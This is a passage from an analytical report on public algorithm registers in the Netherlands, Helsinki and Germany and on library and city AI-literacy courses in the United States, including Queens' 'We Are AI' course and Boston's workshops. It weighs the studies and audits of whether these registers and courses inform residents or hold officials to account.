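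Nobody knows how many systems ought to be in the register. The Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that organisations had published 2% of impactful government algorithms by December 2024. That percentage relies on an estimated total, and the register has more than doubled since, but most of these algorithms would be in it now only if the estimated total were many times too high. Counting the entries doesn't give the number of distinct systems either, because organisations that use the same program each file their own entry.

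Helsinki gives no total on the page that introduces its register, so the register's growth since its first five entries is harder to follow. Das and Guha found 17 countries with some kind of national register or inventory. By adding collections that cover several countries, they assembled 8,368 records about 72 countries, including 3,611 from the American inventory, 179 from Norway's, 133 from Britain's and 120 from France's. They left out registers run by single cities, such as the later ones in Nantes, Antibes and Lyon. They also warn against treating any of these lists as a complete count. When they compared the Dutch register with a European collection that had 168 Dutch cases, they could confirm only nine systems that appeared in both.

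Dutch authorities have no general legal duty to register their algorithms. The government announced one in December 2022, and visitors to the Algorithm Register can still read that it is coming. But in MinBZK's *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), officials who had explored the idea told the state secretary that a law would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. On 9 September 2025 the state secretary, Van Marum, told parliament that he did not think the time was right for a legal duty. In his letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he relies instead on better auditing and on organisations answering to their own elected councils or boards. The argument about delay is hard to judge, because a law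 would take time to pass but the ministry could have kept encouraging voluntary entries in the meantime.

Central government is under more political pressure than the cities to register its algorithms. The IT magazine Computable reported that the lower house passed a motion calling on central government to register all new high-risk algorithms, though the motion is not legally binding. Ministries have since set themselves deadlines. The infrastructure ministry, for example, told the house that it would publish its high-risk systems in 2025 and all its impactful ones by 2026. The AI Act separately provides for a European database of certain high-risk systems, but this does not make the Dutch register a legal requirement.

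Without a legal duty to register, an agency can leave out even an algorithm used in an area as notorious as childcare benefits. Since 2022 the national benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them personal help before they fall into debt. More than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer by June 2024. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in the algorithm and worried that the agency could use what parents told their helpers for fraud investigations. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (5 December 2026) reported that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it.

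## Do algorithm registers inform residents or hold officials to account?

Residents can benefit from an algorithm register by learning something they can use. They can also benefit without knowing it exists, if a journalist or an ombudsman reads an entry and presses the city to fix a bad system, or if officials take more care because they have to publish how they use algorithms. A register might therefore be worth keeping even if residents ignore it, and wide readership doesn't guarantee that the city will change anything.

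### How many people read a register

In July 2023 the Dutch state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen told parliament that more than 10,000 people had visited the national algorithm register since it opened the previous December, an average of about 400 a week (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)*, 2023). The figure excludes Amsterdam's register, which was still separate. Four hundred visitors a week is not many for a country of about 18 million people, and some of them were probably officials, researchers and journalists. The register held only 123 algorithms at the time, so traffic may be very different now.

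Visits are a poor measure of whether a register helps people. It would be more useful to know how many people wrote to the contact address in an entry, how many got an answer, and how many cited an entry when they objected to a decision. The ministry's public dashboard for the Algorithm Register counts organisations and entries, not visitors, questions or objections. According to the register's *Cookies* page, the ministry does record which pages people view, which website they came from and whether they left immediately. It could therefore publish how many people open the entry on Amsterdam's home valuations and how many leave at once. Counting objections would be harder, because residents send them to the authority that made the decision and the ministry would have to ask each one. Helsinki invites feedback on its systems, and Amsterdam put a response form under the entries in its old register,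 but this doesn't show how many people replied.

Most people have probably never heard of the national register. The *Algoritme Vertrouwensmonitor* (2025), by the consultancy KPMG, found that public awareness of it was growing but still low.

The best evidence of what readers think of the register is ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study the interior ministry commissioned. ICTU, which runs IT projects for Dutch authorities, interviewed 50 people in May and June 2023 and watched them use the site. Of these, 27 were glad that the register existed, but 28 did not find it very useful yet, and 31 thought that its aims and intended readers were unclear and that it was achieving none of its possible aims. The texts were hard to read for 28 of them, who complained of jargon and abbreviations. A search for "parkeren" (to park) returned nothing, while its stem, "parkeer", worked.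 Interviewees also pointed out that someone with a problem often knows which organisation caused it but not what the algorithm is called.

Only four of the 43 interviews were with residents. The rest were with regulators, academics, campaigners, officials, business people and others, many of whom also commented as private citizens. Most of the 28 people who said the register was not yet useful to them as citizens were professionals putting themselves in a resident's place. They probably understated the difficulty, since a text that a regulator finds hard to read is unlikely to be easier for a resident whose welfare claim the city refused. The register has also changed since 2023. By the time ICTU published its results, the ministry had redesigned the home page and added to the frequently asked questions, and the register now has more than ten times as many entries.

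Thirteen interviewees wanted to see the decision rules and find out how an algorithm had used their own data. A better search function would not provide this information, because each register entry describes a system rather than individual cases.

### The dispute over the first registers

Academics were arguing about registers before there was any evidence on their use. Within a month of the launch in Amsterdam and Helsinki, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published a letter welcoming them. He thought they could help people see AI as an ordinary public utility, useful for running complicated cities, rather than something to fear. He also expected them to improve officials' behaviour, because he thought the mere possibility of being watched was enough to affect how a city used AI.

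Cath and Jansen (2021), who had done fieldwork on digital government in the Netherlands, disagreed. Their paper, *Dutch Comfort*, looked at what the cities had left out. Amsterdam's three entries were systems for checking parked cars, sorting residents' complaints about public space, and estimating how likely someone was to be illegally renting out a home to tourists. Most of Helsinki's five were chatbots. Neither city listed anything used in welfare or law enforcement, although the childcare benefits affair had just brought down the Dutch government. Amsterdam also listed only the city's own systems, so a resident could read about the cars the city used to scan number plates but not about commercial scanning cars in the same streets or the police's trials of facial recognition. During 2021 two Amsterdam entries disappeared from the register's home page, and Cath and Jansen could not find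 out why.

They worried that a register like this could pass for oversight, and called this "ethics theater", by analogy with airport checks that make passengers feel safe without making them much safer. They also objected that a city has usually decided to use a system before registering it, so the register does not prompt anyone to ask whether the city needs the system. And they doubted that scrutiny alone would change officials' behaviour, because it usually falls to a few overworked experts, campaigners and journalists with little money.

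The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Cath and Jansen called the registers a laudable first step, and the cities' own white paper had described them in similar terms. Amsterdam officials told Cath and Jansen that they knew about the registers' limitations. Some of the systems listed early on could also do harm. For example, a model that estimates who is renting illegally can lead to inspectors visiting someone's home. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the cities would go on to list the systems that could embarrass them, which Cath and Jansen thought unlikely.

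The city that uses Avola to check welfare claims lists it in an algorithm register, and Amsterdam lists its scheme for young people at risk of offending. But *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the Amsterdam entry does not make clear which algorithm the city used. The algorithm, ProKid+, was meant to predict which young people were more likely to commit a crime, and the city no longer uses it in the scheme.

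Bagchi found larger gaps elsewhere. In September 2025 Breda had no entries, although journalists at Follow the Money had reported in 2024 that the city had searched data for signs of fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods. Officials visited people's homes based on the results. The city knew it had no legal basis for this and ignored its own data protection officer. Tilburg had registered thirteen algorithms at once, none of them for profiling people or detecting fraud. Rotterdam had 18 entries, while the city's own Court of Audit had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Some cities registered parking checks or the facial recognition used at passport desks and others did not, although nearly all use both.

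This last example suggests that some of the gaps come from cities interpreting the criteria differently, not from concealment. Some cities have also added entries since. By June 2026 Breda had two, Nijmegen had gone from none to four, and Almere from one to fifteen. Still, a resident of Breda who consulted the register in 2025 would have found nothing about the city's most intrusive known use of data, which is close to what Cath and Jansen had feared.

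In June 2026, the national Algorithm Register had 757 entries in its lowest category, "other algorithms", 653 classed as impactful and only 41 classed as high-risk AI systems. Authorities might be leaving some high-risk systems out of the register, or they might use few of them because much of their software follows fixed rules and does not count as AI under the AI Act.

### What filling in the form does to officials

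The most detailed study of how Dutch authorities and watchdogs see the registers is Esther Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025), which draws on 27 interviews and 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that kept registers, and others for regulators and campaign groups that might be expected to use them. She presented early results from five registers in a talk with Martijn van Vliet, a researcher with the Dutch police, after interviewing six managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdog groups.

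*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises one researcher's findings that public organisations disclosed information selectively and that neither regulators nor watchdogs found the registers useful. At the time of her research, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of the algorithm's effects on fundamental rights. The 5% measures what editors published, not how many assessments authorities carried out. Some of ICTU's interviewees knew of data protection assessments that authorities had done but not mentioned in the register. A watchdog has to ask for an assessment that isn't in the register, whether or not one was done.

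*AI Registers for Public Organizations*, a talk by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023), gives a sense of why people were disappointed with registers. One interviewee recalled that the original aim was to let citizens check that nobody was discriminating unlawfully. The aim had since become "more transparency about algorithms", which was so vague that the interviewee could no longer say what information an entry needed. Another complained that organisations wanted a register but would not pay to keep it up to date, so it became "a kind of token gesture".

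Nieuwenhuizen also found a benefit of registers, which she calls a disciplining effect. Officials who have to fill in the form must ask whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage the risks. If they cannot answer, they may fix the system or drop it, which could benefit residents who don't know that the register exists. She concludes that registers are a meaningful box-ticking exercise for the organisations but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

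How much the form disciplines officials seems to depend on when they fill it in. Van Vliet studied six organisations and described a sequence of listing the algorithms, classifying their risks, documenting them internally, reviewing the documents, publishing the entry and keeping it up to date. Some organisations saw the register as a way of governing their algorithms, while others saw it as the last step after finishing a system, when it is expensive to discover that the system has no legal basis.

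Most of these steps don't require a public website. According to NL Digital Government, Amsterdam's internal checks start with whether the city should want the system at all. The city also has an information sheet that gets project teams to discuss what a technology is worth. In Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*, the interviewee Kok makes the same point about Rotterdam, arguing that a city should set limits when it designs a system and not rely on publishing its algorithms afterwards. If that is right, some of the benefit officials attribute to the register comes from the internal checks. But busy officials may only do the checks because they have promised to publish.

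The evidence for the disciplining effect comes from interviews, and Nieuwenhuizen herself describes the effect as potential. Managers who have spent time on a register have some reason to believe it was worthwhile, so a count of the systems that authorities changed or withdrew while preparing an entry would be more convincing. Her results fit Floridi's prediction better than his critics might have expected, with one difference. He expected officials to behave well because someone might be watching, but the regulators and watchdogs she spoke to were getting little out of the registers. Officials may take less care over their entries once they realise this.

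### What outsiders found when they checked

Bagchi tested whether Dutch municipalities could back up what they said about their algorithms. She filed freedom of information requests with the ten largest, asking for their impact assessments and bias analyses. She limited the requests to algorithms used in social services and law enforcement to detect fraud or profile people by risk, because these intrude most on residents' lives.

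At least eight of the ten cities missed the statutory four-week deadline for replying. Only Nijmegen met it, according to *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, Bits of Freedom's English summary, but Bagchi writes in the full Dutch report that two cities did. Four cities, Amsterdam, Utrecht, Groningen and Nijmegen, supplied documents that she could analyse. Some assessments were missing and others were too limited, and she concluded that municipalities often had no legal basis for using the algorithms.

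A long list of entries did not guarantee a prompt answer. Nijmegen had no entries in the register in September 2025, while Utrecht had 41 and missed the deadline. Bits of Freedom campaigns for compulsory registration, but that hardly affects whether a letter arrived on time. The test covers only one request to each of ten cities, and a late reply may mean that the legal department was short of staff, not that the documents were missing. Whatever the reason, the delay matters to someone who wants to check an entry. A homeowner in Amsterdam has six weeks to object to her valuation. If she reads that the city has carried out a data protection assessment of its valuation model and asks to see it, she could easily spend most of that time waiting. Bagchi recommends that cities publish the assessments without waiting for a request, and she rejects the argument that this would give away sensitive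 information.

Germany has no national register, but two platforms serve some of the same functions. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") lists AI in public administration, and the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a platform for AI research and industry, lists 1,305 projects. Peljto and colleagues made checklists from the requirements in a 2025 proposal for a German register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and compared them with what the public could see on each site. They rated each requirement as met, partly met, not met, or impossible to judge from outside.

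Both sites covered basic facts reasonably well, such as what a system is for and who runs it, but were much weaker on risk. The Marktplatz has fields for data protection assessments, but the researchers found them empty, without explanation, for every system they analysed. The Plattform has no such fields. Neither site lets residents comment on a particular system. The researchers also found no systems from the federal criminal police or the federal police on either site, despite credible reports that German police use AI. Cath and Jansen had pointed out the same gap in Amsterdam five years earlier.

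The audit's checklists give every requirement the same weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights, as the researchers point out. They also judged the sites against someone else's plan for a national register, which the Plattform was never meant to be. They examined what the sites contained but did not ask anyone who used them. The audit is good evidence that an authority can create a field for the most important information and leave it blank, but it shows little about whether residents would have read that information.

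A legal duty to register algorithms could reduce the number of missing entries. Britain made its recording standard for algorithms compulsory for central government departments in 2024, and 27 of the 50 people ICTU interviewed wanted Dutch registration to be compulsory too. The Dutch state secretary said in September 2025 that the time was not right for this, but a bill published for consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl would require authorities to publish in the register. Compulsion would probably do less for the quality of entries, because someone would still have to read them and object to poor ones.

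### Who should the entries be for?

Publishing information about an algorithm does not by itself make anyone accountable. Officials are accountable when they have to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge the explanation and do something about it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), whose argument Peljto and colleagues take up, hold that transparency leads to accountability only where there is a critical audience, meaning people who can interpret what an authority discloses and act on it.

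An Amsterdam homeowner who finds the register entry on her home's valuation and notices what is missing still has to find someone who is obliged to answer her, and the answer would not help the next homeowner. An ombudsman who reads the same entry can recommend a change that affects every home in the city.

Nieuwenhuizen therefore proposes that if the goal is outside accountability, authorities should write their registers for transparency intermediaries, the organisations that examine government on the public's behalf, rather than for residents. A regulator or campaign group would learn more from error rates, the full impact assessment, the supplier's name and a record of past changes than from a friendly paragraph on why the city values property. Editors tend to leave out these details to keep the text simple. According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, her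 dissertation argues more generally that an authority cannot serve residents, regulators, journalists and politicians with the same information.

An earlier test of a smaller register had similar results. In *Transparante Algoritmen bij Justid*, a review for the Open State Foundation, Vos-Goedhart (2023) tested the register of the Dutch judicial information service with a panel of residents and a group of experts. Both groups missed a good deal of information, and he made separate recommendations for each.

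There are still good reasons to write registers for residents. The ministry intended its register mainly for them. In the letter that the Tweede Kamer published in September 2025, the state secretary acknowledged that the register increasingly serves authorities, supervisors and researchers, but he did not present this as a reason to stop writing for the public. In a book chapter on improving registers, Meijen and Gujela recommend making them work for people without expertise, which they see as necessary for public trust. They also want governments to combine registers with wider education about data and digital technology. In the Finnish consultation on AI in public services, most participants wanted to know whether a human or a machine had made a decision about them, and a document written for auditors would be a poor way to tell them.

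Watchdogs also depend on residents to report problems. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI algoritmerisicos Nederland najaar 2023* (2023) found that only a few Dutch supervisors were receiving reports of incidents involving algorithms. The authority, which supervises data protection, suggested that one cause might be a lack of transparency about the role of algorithms. Claimants who don't know that an algorithm was involved may complain to an ombudsman about a rude letter, or not complain at all. Register entries written only for specialists would make this worse.

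The specialists probably lack the time as well. Cath and Jansen's point about underfunded experts applies more strongly to a register of 1,450 entries than to one of three. Campaigners and journalists will understandably examine fraud detection before home valuation, so a slightly inflated tax bill could go unexamined for years. Ombudsmen can already demand documents that no city would publish, so they need the register mainly to find out that a system exists. A short, accurate entry is enough for that.

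Not all intermediaries are experts. *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide by the Amsterdam research organisation Waag, advises people who help others with digital services to look up the algorithm that affected their client and read the official description. Waag warns that making an algorithm visible matters only if citizens and their helpers know how to use the information. A library volunteer who follows this advice may be reading the entry aloud, so she needs plain language as much as the client does.

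The proposal works better if authorities write for both general readers and experts. Several of the people ICTU interviewed suggested dividing each entry into basic, more detailed and technical information. Peljto and colleagues similarly suggest attaching technical documents to an entry, so that experts can read beyond the summary. The Dutch form already does this in part by reserving one field for experts. But writing for both takes more work, and editors who now leave fields empty are unlikely to write two good versions. An authority with little time might do best to publish the documents it already has and concentrate on a short, clear summary.

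Even a clear summary helps only the people who find it. Eight of the people ICTU interviewed wanted decision letters to name any algorithm that contributed to the decision. If the letter refusing the welfare claim did this, and gave a telephone number and the address of the algorithm's entry on Avola, it would inform a woman who has never heard of the register. She could also show the letter to a volunteer at the library or quote it to the ombudsman. Each authority writes its own letters, so the ministry cannot make this change by improving its website.

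## Do library and city courses help residents understand AI?

A letter that names the algorithm behind a decision helps only residents who know what to ask about it. Libraries and city governments now run AI courses that could teach them what to ask. Some courses explain what AI is and where people come across it. Many train people to use AI tools, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few prepare people to judge or influence how government uses AI. The woman whose welfare claim the city refused would gain most from a course on government's use of AI. Learning to write a CV with a chatbot might help her find work, but it wouldn't help her understand why the program rejected her claim.

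Mila Gascó-Hernández, research director at the University at Albany's Center for Technology in Government, says libraries help people go from knowing about AI to using it and then to "making decisions about AI" (Route Fifty, *How libraries can help the public engage with AI*, 2026). Her centre has been studying how far libraries get people through these stages, in a three-year project with the Urban Libraries Council, an association of mainly big-city library systems.

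### What American libraries teach

The project began with a search for existing AI programmes between November 2023 and February 2024. Huang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Communities*, checked the publications of three library associations, the websites of the council's 173 members and the results of a wider online search. They found 91 programmes in the United States and Canada and reviewed the 80 in the United States.

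They sorted these programmes by aim, either raising awareness or building skills. Of the roughly 40 examples they describe, about 15 are talks, exhibitions or podcasts to raise awareness, and about 25 are lectures, courses or workshops to build skills. They picked the examples for being innovative, so the proportions among all 80 may differ. They had no category for judging or influencing government's use of AI, and only a handful of the examples come close to it. These include a Queens course called "We Are AI" and "AI for Communities", which the non-profit Women in AI Ethics ran at libraries in Brooklyn and San Mateo County, California, to teach people about the risks of algorithms.

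Most of the programmes were one-off events, and most did not focus on the groups that government software is most likely to harm. The San Francisco library's ChatGPT class in Chinese, held at its Chinatown branch, was an exception. Libraries also rarely worked with government agencies on AI programmes, so a resident who brought a question about a benefit decision to a class was unlikely to meet anyone from the office that made the decision.

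Libraries have added many programmes in the nearly three years since the search. San José, for example, opened an AI learning centre in its main library in spring 2026. But the newer programmes that Route Fifty describes are also mostly about jobs and technical skills.

After the search, the project chose four libraries for closer study, and the researchers interviewed staff at each. The Urban Libraries Council's *Partnership with University at Albany’s Center for Technology in Government* lists the four as Queens, Frisco in Texas, Palo Alto in California and Schaumburg in Illinois. Their offerings are sorted by aim below.

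| Library | Knowing what AI is | Using AI tools | Judging or influencing government's use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | Introductory lectures; most of "We Are AI" | ChatGPT and Gemini for job hunting; robotics for children | The last week of "We Are AI"; one public hearing |
| Frisco | Demonstrations in the lobby; beginners' classes | Classes on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and others; coding kits to borrow | None described |
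| Palo Alto | Talks on AI in higher education; digital literacy for older people | Robot programming; storytelling with AI | None described |
| Schaumburg | An introductory lecture, "Conversation with AI" | A recurring workshop, "ChatGPT & AI" | A partnership with the League of Women Voters on AI in politics |

Schaumburg's entry in the last column is generous, because the library's work with the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that informs voters, concerns how AI affects politics. A resident could learn a lot from it about faked campaign videos without learning anything about the software a welfare office uses.

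*How Could Public Libraries Empower Communities to Participate in Government AI Initiatives?* (Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and Gil-Garcia, 2025) draws on 34 interviews with staff in Queens, Palo Alto and Schaumburg. It compares what the libraries did with the levels of public participation that scholars distinguish, which range from informing people and asking for their views to working with them on a decision or letting them make it. The libraries informed people, held conversations and collected some feedback, but the researchers saw no sign of the higher levels. They still think that libraries have laid a foundation for participation, because people who know nothing about AI can hardly take part in decisions about it.

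That seems reasonable, but the foundation is strongest in places that probably need it least. Nearly 75% of adults in Palo Alto have a bachelor's degree, compared with more than 65% in Frisco, 47% in Schaumburg and 35% in Queens. Palo Alto's median household income is close to $195,000. The researchers picked libraries that already offered a lot on AI, so these four cannot represent the whole country, but richer towns may well tend to have more AI classes. Staff in Palo Alto point out that not everyone there has the same chance to learn about AI.

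In September 2026 the University at Albany announced new research from the project. Libraries can play an important part in helping communities evaluate AI critically, understand its risks and take part in decisions about its use, according to the university's *UAlbany Study Examines Public Library AI Programs* (2026). This claim is about what libraries could do. The project relies mainly on surveys of libraries and interviews with their staff, so it provides good evidence of what libraries offer and what librarians think of it, but little evidence of what residents learned.

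### A public hearing in Queens

Queens is the only one of the four libraries that has brought residents and officials together over government software. In 2018 New York City set up a task force to recommend how it should handle automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions or helps officials make them. The Queens Public Library, which has 62 branches in a borough of 2.4 million people, took part and hosted a public hearing where residents could raise concerns. *Empowering Communities*, a case study of the library by Huang, Gascó-Hernández and colleagues (2025), treats this hearing as the library's one clear example of civic engagement on AI.

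The task force's November 2019 report recommended more public discussion and a central structure to guide city agencies in using such systems. The mayor also created a post to oversee the city's algorithms. Some members had complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems it used, which made it hard to recommend anything specific. A resident who came to the hearing worried about a particular system would have learned little about it from the result. But the hearing let residents speak to people whose job was to advise the mayor, which library courses do not.

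The researchers interviewed the library's staff in late 2024 and found that the library had organised nothing similar in the previous few years. They suggest the hearing as a starting point if the library wants to try again. Another attempt would probably work better if the city first published a list of its AI systems, so that people had something specific to respond to.

The hearing's one lasting effect was "We Are AI", which library staff developed after noticing how many people wanted to know more about AI. Their partners were New York University's Center for Responsible AI, whose director, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, had sat on the task force, and Peer 2 Peer University, an open-education non-profit. The partners wanted residents to be able to evaluate how organisations, particularly government agencies, use AI, and to have a say in it.

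### "We Are AI", week by week

The partners tested the course on librarians in 2021, then ran it for two small groups of library users, one of them led by librarians who had taken part in the test. According to *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), a facilitator, who need not be an expert, guides a small group through five 90-minute meetings. At each meeting the group warms up, watches a video of about ten minutes and works through an exercise together. The course has no homework and requires no mathematics or programming. The organisers have also published a comic book for each week, in English, Spanish and Ukrainian.

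In the first week, the group learns what an algorithm is by thinking about how to bake bread. Each person then writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup, and they discuss whose is best. No recipe is best for everyone, because a parent, a chef and a café owner want different things from a soup. The exercise is a good introduction to rule-based software like Avola, because somebody has to write its rules too, and decide what they are for.

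The second week covers software that learns from data, such as a smart light that works out when to switch itself on and a bank's system for spotting credit card fraud. Participants learn that the people who build the software decide which mistakes it should try hardest to avoid. A bank can catch more thieves by blocking more honest payments, or let more thieves through to block fewer. A welfare office that uses a model to look for fraud faces the same choice, and a claimant who understood this could ask how often the model wrongly flags honest people.

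The third week covers ethics, starting with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The organisers use the problem to criticise the idea that a machine can behave ethically just by minimising deaths. The group then discusses Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, and fills in a table of the ethical issues. This week is the least related to the work of a city office, but it does make participants think about who is responsible when software, its makers and a human supervisor all contributed to an outcome.

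The fourth week covers bias. Participants learn to distinguish prejudices that predate the system, problems caused by its technical design, and problems that appear only when people use it in circumstances the designers did not foresee. They try a simulation of a fictional company, Stock Mart, whose hiring software discriminates severely, and discuss where the bias came from. In Queens the group also looked at how errors in data lead to poor predictions, which is similar to what went wrong for the welfare claimant.

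In the last week, participants examine software that government uses to estimate the risk that a child will be hurt or killed in a family the authorities suspect of neglect or abuse. Huang and colleagues report that the Queens group evaluated a real tool, which the city's Administration for Children's Services uses in its risk and safety assessments. Stoyanovich and colleagues instead describe a fictional but realistic child protection department. The organisers may have changed the case between runs of the course. A real local tool seems much better, since a parent in Queens might one day have to deal with it and could ask the agency about it by name.

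At the end, the facilitator encourages everyone to learn more, teach others and speak up about proposed laws on AI, but none of the exercises involves reading a decision letter, asking an agency for the data it holds or writing an objection. The course would have helped the welfare claimant understand what could have gone wrong in her case, but not what to do about it or by when.

### What the evaluation measured

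Stoyanovich and colleagues evaluated two later runs of the course, both for university employees rather than the general public. In the summer of 2023, 15 employees of New York University took it in person. That autumn, 26 employees of the university's Abu Dhabi campus took it online. Of the 41 participants, 24 were librarians and most of the others were administrators. The organisers chose librarians because they can pass on what they learn. Two people from the summer group led the autumn one.

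Before and after the course, participants rated their own understanding of AI out of 10.

| Group | Answered both surveys | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, summer 2023 | 12 of 15 | 4.08 | 6.33 |
| Abu Dhabi, autumn 2023 | 18 of 26 | 4.19 | 5.89 |

Two thirds of those who answered said the course had improved their understanding substantially or very substantially, and the rest reported at least a moderate improvement. When asked afterwards to define responsible AI, they used ideas from the course, such as testing, regulation and dealing with bias. But most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. This is a pity, because much of the software in city offices consists of fairly simple algorithms.

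The ratings rose by about two points in both groups, which is encouraging given that the second group had new facilitators and met online. But the ratings measure how well people think they understand something, and five friendly meetings with colleagues could raise anyone's confidence. The participants had all volunteered, and the organisers did not compare them with similar people who had not taken the course. University librarians are also used to learning from texts and discussions, so the results are little evidence of how a Queens resident who left school at 15 would do.

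There is less evidence about the residents who took the course in Queens. Staff told Huang and colleagues that feedback was generally positive but that some people with little knowledge of AI found the course difficult. The library has tried to make its AI programmes easier to follow. More than half the borough's residents speak a language other than English at home. *Enabling Inclusive Civic Engagement in AI Initiatives*, by Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and Gil-Garcia, reports that the library teaches and advertises some of its AI programmes in several languages and uses course examples that reflect racial and economic diversity. Its staff have also spoken about AI to clergy at a local church, which can reach people who might never look at the library's events calendar.

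The evidence from Frisco also comes from staff. *Empowering Communities* (Gascó-Hernández, Sari and colleagues, 2026) reports that they believe the classes correct misconceptions from the media and make people less afraid of AI. The staff meet the public every week and may well be right. But a resident who is less afraid of AI isn't necessarily able to question a decision, and might even be less likely to try.

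A survey at the end of a course cannot show whether participants later asked about or challenged a decision. Organisers could find out without much difficulty. They could give participants a letter like the one the welfare claimant received and ask what they would want to know, whom they would write to and how long they had to do it. They could repeat the exercise six months later and compare the answers with those of people still on the waiting list. They could also ask whether anyone had used what they learned with a real authority, although in a group of twenty perhaps nobody would have needed to.

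Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill plan to work with public libraries across the state to study how communities respond to AI and to develop ways of teaching it that suit each one, according to GovTech's *UNC to Partner With Public Libraries for Statewide AI Study* (2026).

### Boston sends the teacher

Few people will take a five-week course. Even if the two public groups in Queens had twenty members each, they would have reached forty people in a borough of 2.4 million. Frisco's shorter classes average about twenty people. The people who sign up for a course are often not those who most need it, a problem the city of Boston has tried to solve.

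Organisations, not individuals, apply for the AI workshops run by Boston's Digital Equity Team, part of the city's technology department. Applicants can be senior centres, libraries, churches, residents' associations or job-training programmes. According to the City of Boston's *AI Literacy Workshops* (2026), the host provides a room, a date, a contact person and an audience of at least twenty. The city provides a trained facilitator, handouts and help with planning for free. It adapts each session to the audience and can run sessions in several languages. The current round ends on 31 December 2026.

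Sending facilitators to places where people already meet could reach older people who don't get training at school or work. A pensioner who has never been online is unlikely to register for an AI class, but he may go to a senior centre on Tuesdays and would probably stay to listen if a facilitator came. The minimum of twenty participants could exclude small groups, such as a support group for people with a rare disability, unless they share a session with another group.

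Hosts can choose from four workshops, on spotting scams, checking whether something online is true, using AI safely in daily life, and using AI at work or to write a CV. These are sensible subjects, and avoiding one scam may save a resident more money than successfully objecting to an official decision. But none of the workshops covers AI that authorities use to make decisions about residents. This is a missed opportunity, because a city is better placed than any library to explain its own software. Boston, which invites suggestions for future workshops, could add one in which someone from a city department brings a real decision letter and explains how the department reached the decision.

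In 2023 the Mayor's Office of New Urban Mechanics, Boston's civic research and design team, ran a workshop for teenagers with the Boston Public Library. They learned to recognise AI, discussed its benefits and harms, and talked about their own part in its future. Huang and colleagues describe it as one of the few cases of a library and a government agency working together on AI.

A facilitator who visits a group once has little chance to find out what people did with the lesson, but the hosts see the same people every week. The city could ask the hosts a few months later whether anyone had spotted a scam or questioned an official letter. This would be a rough measure, but better than counting attendance.

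### Do the classes promote the products?

Some library classes look a lot like product demonstrations. Frisco offers "Intro to ChatGPT" and "Copilot AI Essentials", and its first AI classes, in 2018, used a Google kit for building a smart speaker. The library in Cambridge, Massachusetts, invited an expert from Google to join a discussion on AI and art. In Louisiana, the East Baton Rouge library hosted "The Rise of AI: How Everyone Can Benefit", a talk by the founder of a company that trains people in AI. One could object that a public institution should not find customers for technology companies, especially when people trust it because it has nothing to sell.

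There are some good reasons to build a class around a named product. Beginners need a tool to practise on, and most people who come to a class have heard of ChatGPT but not of "large language models", so the product's name tells them what the class is about. Frisco's staff teach several competing tools, including Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, which suggests they aren't promoting any one of them. At its pop-up sessions in the lobby, visitors can also discuss how AI affects jobs and copyright. Schaumburg's workshop on ChatGPT covers the tool's limitations and the concerns about it. The content of a class probably matters more than its title, but it is harder to check from outside.

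Libraries could also end up promoting AI in general, even if they favour no company. Sam Helmick, president of the American Library Association, told Route Fifty that AI programmes can help governments because communities become more open to AI-based policies once they understand what the technology does, including its harms. Governments might welcome this, since in one survey only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. But someone who learns in the second week of "We Are AI" that officials choose which mistakes a system makes might reasonably trust the welfare office less. If a city judged its courses by how much trust they produced, teachers would have a reason to leave out cases where software harmed people. Helmick also thinks that governments have adopted AI too hastily and that libraries can slow adoption by bringing the community into the discussion.

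Some librarians have been looking for ways to talk about AI without recommending it. At the association's annual conference in June 2026, a panel discussed the ethics of generative AI and advised both libraries that adopt it and those that decide not to, according to American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026). In September WebJunction, a training site for librarians, held an online session on hosting discussions where communities decide for themselves what a good future with AI would be. The session was also meant to offer advice on how to respond when library users bring up AI, according to WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026).

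The public seems to have some interest in a more sceptical approach. In October 2026, a technology workshop called "Bye Bye AI" at the small library in Chatham, New York, went viral. Stillman (2026), in *My Tiny Hometown Library Put on a ‘Bye Bye AI’ Event*, takes this as a sign of a growing backlash, although people may have shared it because they found it funny.

Both enthusiastic and sceptical classes about AI mostly cover tools that people can choose whether to use, and seldom cover the software used in welfare offices.

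## Can libraries and help desks give residents access to AI-driven services?

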